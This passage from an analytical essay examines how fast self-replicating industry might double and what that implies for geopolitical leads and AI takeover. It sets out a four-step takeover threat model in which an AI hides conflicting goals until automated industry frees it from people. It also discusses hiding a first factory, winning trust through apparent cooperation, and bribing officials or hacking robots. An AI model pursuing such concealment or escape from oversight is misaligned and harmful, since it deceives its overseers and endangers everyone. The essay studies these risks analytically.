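The ratio stops growing once the rival starts, because both then grow at the same rate.

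| Doubling time | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 37-fold | Nearly 2 million-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 years | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

A country would run out of energy or land before it got two million times ahead. But the table shows why the doubling time matters more here than in the argument about chips. If industry doubles every three years, a two-year lead would create a smaller gap than many that already exist between countries, but if it doubles every five weeks, even a six-month lead could be decisive.

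The fourfold advantage also takes time to appear. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output first doubles after about four years. A country that started two years early would then have less than twice its rival's energy output, and the lead would approach fourfold only as both countries neared steady growth.

Starting size matters as well. A country with a quarter of the world's industry would have to triple its industry to match everyone else combined. If it doubled every year and the others started doubling at the same rate two years later, it would end up with 57% of the total. Against a single rival with twice its industry, a one-year lead would only make them equal.

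The rival might also grow faster. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Suppose such a country starts a year late but its industry doubles every ten months, while the leader's doubles every twelve. It catches up six years after the leader started, when both have grown 64-fold. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* imagines a similar rivalry, with China in 2028–2030 five times ahead in energy, talent and robots but five times behind in capital and computing power.

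Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. At 2% growth a year, output per person takes 35 years to double, which may be where that figure comes from. But that growth comes largely from better technology, whereas an automated economy could double just by building more of the same machines. It could then make twice as many weapons, but they would not be 30 years more advanced. To gain that lead, the country would need to put its extra output into research, which has its own delays.

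Outproducing a rival also takes time, and the rival can act in the meantime. In one ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an AI adviser warns the US president that China might go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons, to avoid falling too far behind. A shorter doubling time would increase the leader's advantage, but it would also give the rival more reason to strike early.

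### When AI no longer needs people

The argument that industrial growth could bring an AI takeover has four steps:

1. Some future AI has goals that conflict with people's.
2. It doesn't act openly while people could switch it off, or while it needs them for electricity, chips and repairs.
3. Automated industry grows until it can supply all of these without people.
4. The AI can then remove people from power without destroying what it runs on.

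The doubling time matters only in the third step, where it affects how long a small automated sector takes to grow large enough. This step amounts to reaching Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which requires full closure but no minimum speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this step might not need ordinary factories. A superintelligence might design organisms or molecular machines that gather their own materials, avoiding the long supply chains behind today's robots and chips. Yudkowsky offers this as one possibility, since people cannot predict everything a superintelligence would invent.

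If such a replicator existed, its exact doubling time would hardly matter. One that doubled every day could grow from a gram to a billion tonnes in 50 days, and one that doubled every week would take about a year. The larger uncertainty is whether designing it would take months or decades of laboratory experiments, which affects the date far more than the growth afterwards. A fast-growing organism would also not be enough on its own, because the AI would need something to run on. Forethought points out that fruit flies show living things can double their computing power in days, but that a fly's brain cannot run the range of software that a chip can.

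### Car plants in *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's scenario gives the most detailed robot-factory version of this argument. It follows a fictional American company and splits into two endings in late 2027. In the first, the company keeps racing against China, and by the end of 2028 special economic zones in both countries make a million robots a month. In the second, the company briefly slows down to make its AI safer, then buys and converts a tenth of America's car plants. That could yield 100,000 robots a month, about one for each car the plants used to make, and the scenario projects a million a month by mid-2028.

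These "robots" include driverless vehicles and machine tools bolted to the floor. With a definition this broad, a million a month is not remarkable, since the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. If the million robots a month were all humanoids of the simple design Epoch AI studied, they would need about 24 times as many precision gearboxes as the world makes today. Converting car plants would provide floor space and assembly lines, but very few gearboxes.

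The conversion is also faster than any in the historical record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligent managers could make it about five times as fast as the conversions of the Second World War. In support, they cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. They discount this claim heavily and call their own figure very uncertain.

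Conversion happens only once, so further growth has to come from robots building factories. In the scenario, the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could trade with the human economy. Part of the evidence is that a car plant produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai plant would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in under five months. But a car plant buys most of that weight as steel and finished parts, and the calculation leaves out the plants that make them.

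The later events require much faster growth than this. In the scenario, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If about 5 million robots existed at the end of 2028 and production doubled every year from a million a month, there would be fewer than 30 million by then. Elsewhere, the scenario suggests that economic growth becomes about 30 times faster than today's, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. If production doubled at that rate, there would be around 35 million robots. Placing one robot on every 100 square metres of a million square kilometres would take ten billion. To get there from 5 million in 14 months, the number would have to double every five or six weeks.

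The scenario therefore relies on doubling times falling quickly from about a year to weeks. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, defended this possibility by noting that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in hours. He called these rates an upper bound and expected growth to start much more slowly, with AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. However, self-replicating industry would have to make machine tools, which grass and duckweed do not.

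A slower robot economy would change the date of the takeover more than its outcome. In the ending where the race continues, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control, and the large robot build-up comes later. By then the AI has won the trust of the company and the government. It cooperates while the robots multiply, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. If the build-up took three times as long, the killing would happen around 2034.

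### Faster and slower scenarios

An AI-generated abstract of an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, gives a doubling time of a few months for output until natural resources run short. *AI 2027* assumes slower growth at first and a similar speed later.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, unlike its predecessor. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to limit AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. According to a footnote that one reader quoted, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite strict limits on AI progress and robot production. That is 7.6 doublings in ten years, or one every 16 months.

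Industrial growth this fast would therefore not require runaway AI. It would also depend partly on a treaty, so nobody could infer from the scenario how fast factories can copy themselves.

### Logistics and time to respond

Many critics think takeover stories ignore logistics. Making AI chips currently takes a global economy, and power grids would fail within days or weeks without maintenance. An AI that killed everyone too soon would lose its electricity, so it would first have to automate mines, power stations and chip plants. People would see this happening and have time to catch the AI misbehaving, bargain with it or shut it down.

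How much time governments would have to respond depends on the doubling time. If they notice automated industry when it is 1% as large as existing industry, it needs 6.6 more doublings to match existing industry. That would take about eight months if it doubles every five weeks, nearly seven years if it doubles every year, and 20 years if it doubles every three years.

The doubling time also determines how much a partial ban would achieve. If countries with nine-tenths of the world's industry banned self-replicating factories, the remaining tenth would need 3.3 doublings to grow as large as the whole had been. The ban would delay growth by more than three years if industry doubled every year, but by only about three weeks if it doubled every week. With weekly doubling, governments would have to stop such factories before any began operating.

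Some people reply that an AI could hide its first factory. Small machines would be easier to hide than large ones, but only for a while. A thousand of Carl Feynman's Autofacs would weigh 50 tonnes and use 3 megawatts, so they might pass for an ordinary factory. A million would use 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Growing from one machine to a thousand takes ten doublings, which is a little under a year if each doubling takes five weeks. If each takes a year, the AI would have to hide the factory for ten years, and buying a thousand machines through a front company would be much easier.

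The AI's apparent cooperation is a stronger reply, because it explains why people might see the factories and do nothing. In *AI 2027*, governments waive regulations for the robot zones and investors compete to fund them. Each week without trouble makes people more trusting. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the AI can wait, since a delay of a few years would only slightly reduce what it could eventually gain in space. Slow industrial growth would then help only if people used the extra time to find out what the AI wanted.

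Others dispute that an AI would need a growing industry at all. With people gone, it might survive on solar panels and abandoned chips, using a few remote-controlled robots to collect and repair them. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. The AI could also make chips more simply, such as by drawing circuits with electron beams. This is slow, but the machines are far easier to build than ASML's, and the AI could fill warehouses with them. Without opponents, it would hardly matter whether industry doubled in one year or ten. But the plan needs robots that can repair each other and keep the power on from the first day, and no one has demonstrated robots that can do this.

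Finally, some routes to takeover need no new factories. An AI could gain power by persuading or bribing officials, by helping a dictator, or by hacking existing robots and weapons. People might also hand over decisions gradually until they could no longer take them back. In these cases people could go on running the mines and power stations under the AI's direction. The doubling time is then a poor guide to whether they lose control, though they keep some bargaining power for as long as the AI needs their work.

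### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Going from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes 13.3 doublings. Starting from 10 million takes half as many. The table shows how many years it takes to reach a billion under different assumptions, with and without a start-up delay in which the number of robots doesn't grow.

| Doubling time | From 100,000, no delay | From 100,000, 2-year delay | From 100,000, 4-year delay | From 10 million, no delay |
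|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 13.3 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 40 | 42 | 44 | 20 |

The Autofac's proposed doubling time is five weeks, while Davidson and Hadshar estimate one year. Yearly robot production now doubles roughly every three years on average, according to Epoch AI, which also warns that production can't grow much faster until new factories open.

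With a doubling time of five weeks, a four-year delay accounts for three-quarters of the total time, so anyone who expects growth that fast should worry mostly about what happens before it begins. With a doubling time of three years, the same delay makes little difference. With a doubling time of one year, the starting number of robots matters most, because beginning with 10 million saves 6.6 years.

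Ordinary industry could provide that larger starting number. If demand surged at the end of 2027 and production followed Epoch AI's plausible range, factories staffed by people would have made 10 million humanoids in 2031, about three and a half years later. An automated industry starting from 100,000 humanoids would have to double every six months to get there as quickly. If it doubled more slowly, delaying full automation would lose little time as long as people kept building robots meanwhile.

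In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. If the count starts at 100,000 robots, the number would have to double every nine months to two years. This is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, even though Lee is far more sceptical about robots. Lee's main disagreement with the forecasters is about when a good enough prototype will exist.

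The example also leaves out the other equipment robots would need to do their work. Three million robots could staff American manufacturing. Giving each of a billion robots as much equipment as those would have would take more than 300 times that sector's present capital, or 8.4 doublings.

### What makes the estimates hard to compare

Even when two sources both give a doubling time of about a year, they may be measuring different things.

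| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Number of robots and similar machines | About a year at first | AI runs them, with today's physical technology |
| *The AI industrial explosion* | Physical output in the fastest-growing mix of industries | 0.5–1.1 years | Free labour, with all output reinvested |
| AI Futures Project, 2027 scenario | Robot economy in special zones | About a year alone, less with trade | Superintelligent managers |
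| AI Futures Project, 2040 scenario | World GDP | 16 months on average in the 2030s | Treaty limits on AI and robots |
| Wiblin and Harris, on Shulman | Economic output | A few months | Cheap superhuman AI |
| Epoch AI | Yearly robot production | About 3 years | People do the work, at today's demand |
| Forethought | Effective training compute | About 3 months recently | Includes better algorithms |

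The number of robots could double while physical output rose by 1%, and physical output could double while GDP rose much less. Davidson and Hadshar support their estimate by noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But these are single products, made by a large economy that did not have to double with them.

Most of the fast estimates also assume nearly full automation, and the date of that automation is more uncertain than the time growth would take afterwards. If a sector needs seven doublings to matter, a doubling time of two years instead of one adds seven years, whereas Binder's dates for AGI are 20 years apart.

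Early growth will not settle the question quickly. A slow start would not rule out fast growth later, since the first doubling in Binder's transition is also the slowest. A fast start would not prove that growth could continue, either. Suppose growth slows smoothly as the number of robots x approaches a limit K:

growth rate = g × (1 − x/K).

If the doubling time is a year when x is tiny, it is only about four days longer when x reaches 1% of the limit and about six weeks longer at 10%. From 10%, another 3.3 doublings at the original pace would reach the limit. Analysts could easily miss a slowdown that small, since their counts of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differed by a factor of two.

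A shortage of one essential part could give even less warning, because production would keep growing at full speed until the part ran out. Rising prices and longer waits for gearboxes, transformers or memory chips would probably reveal such a limit before growth in the number of robots slowed.
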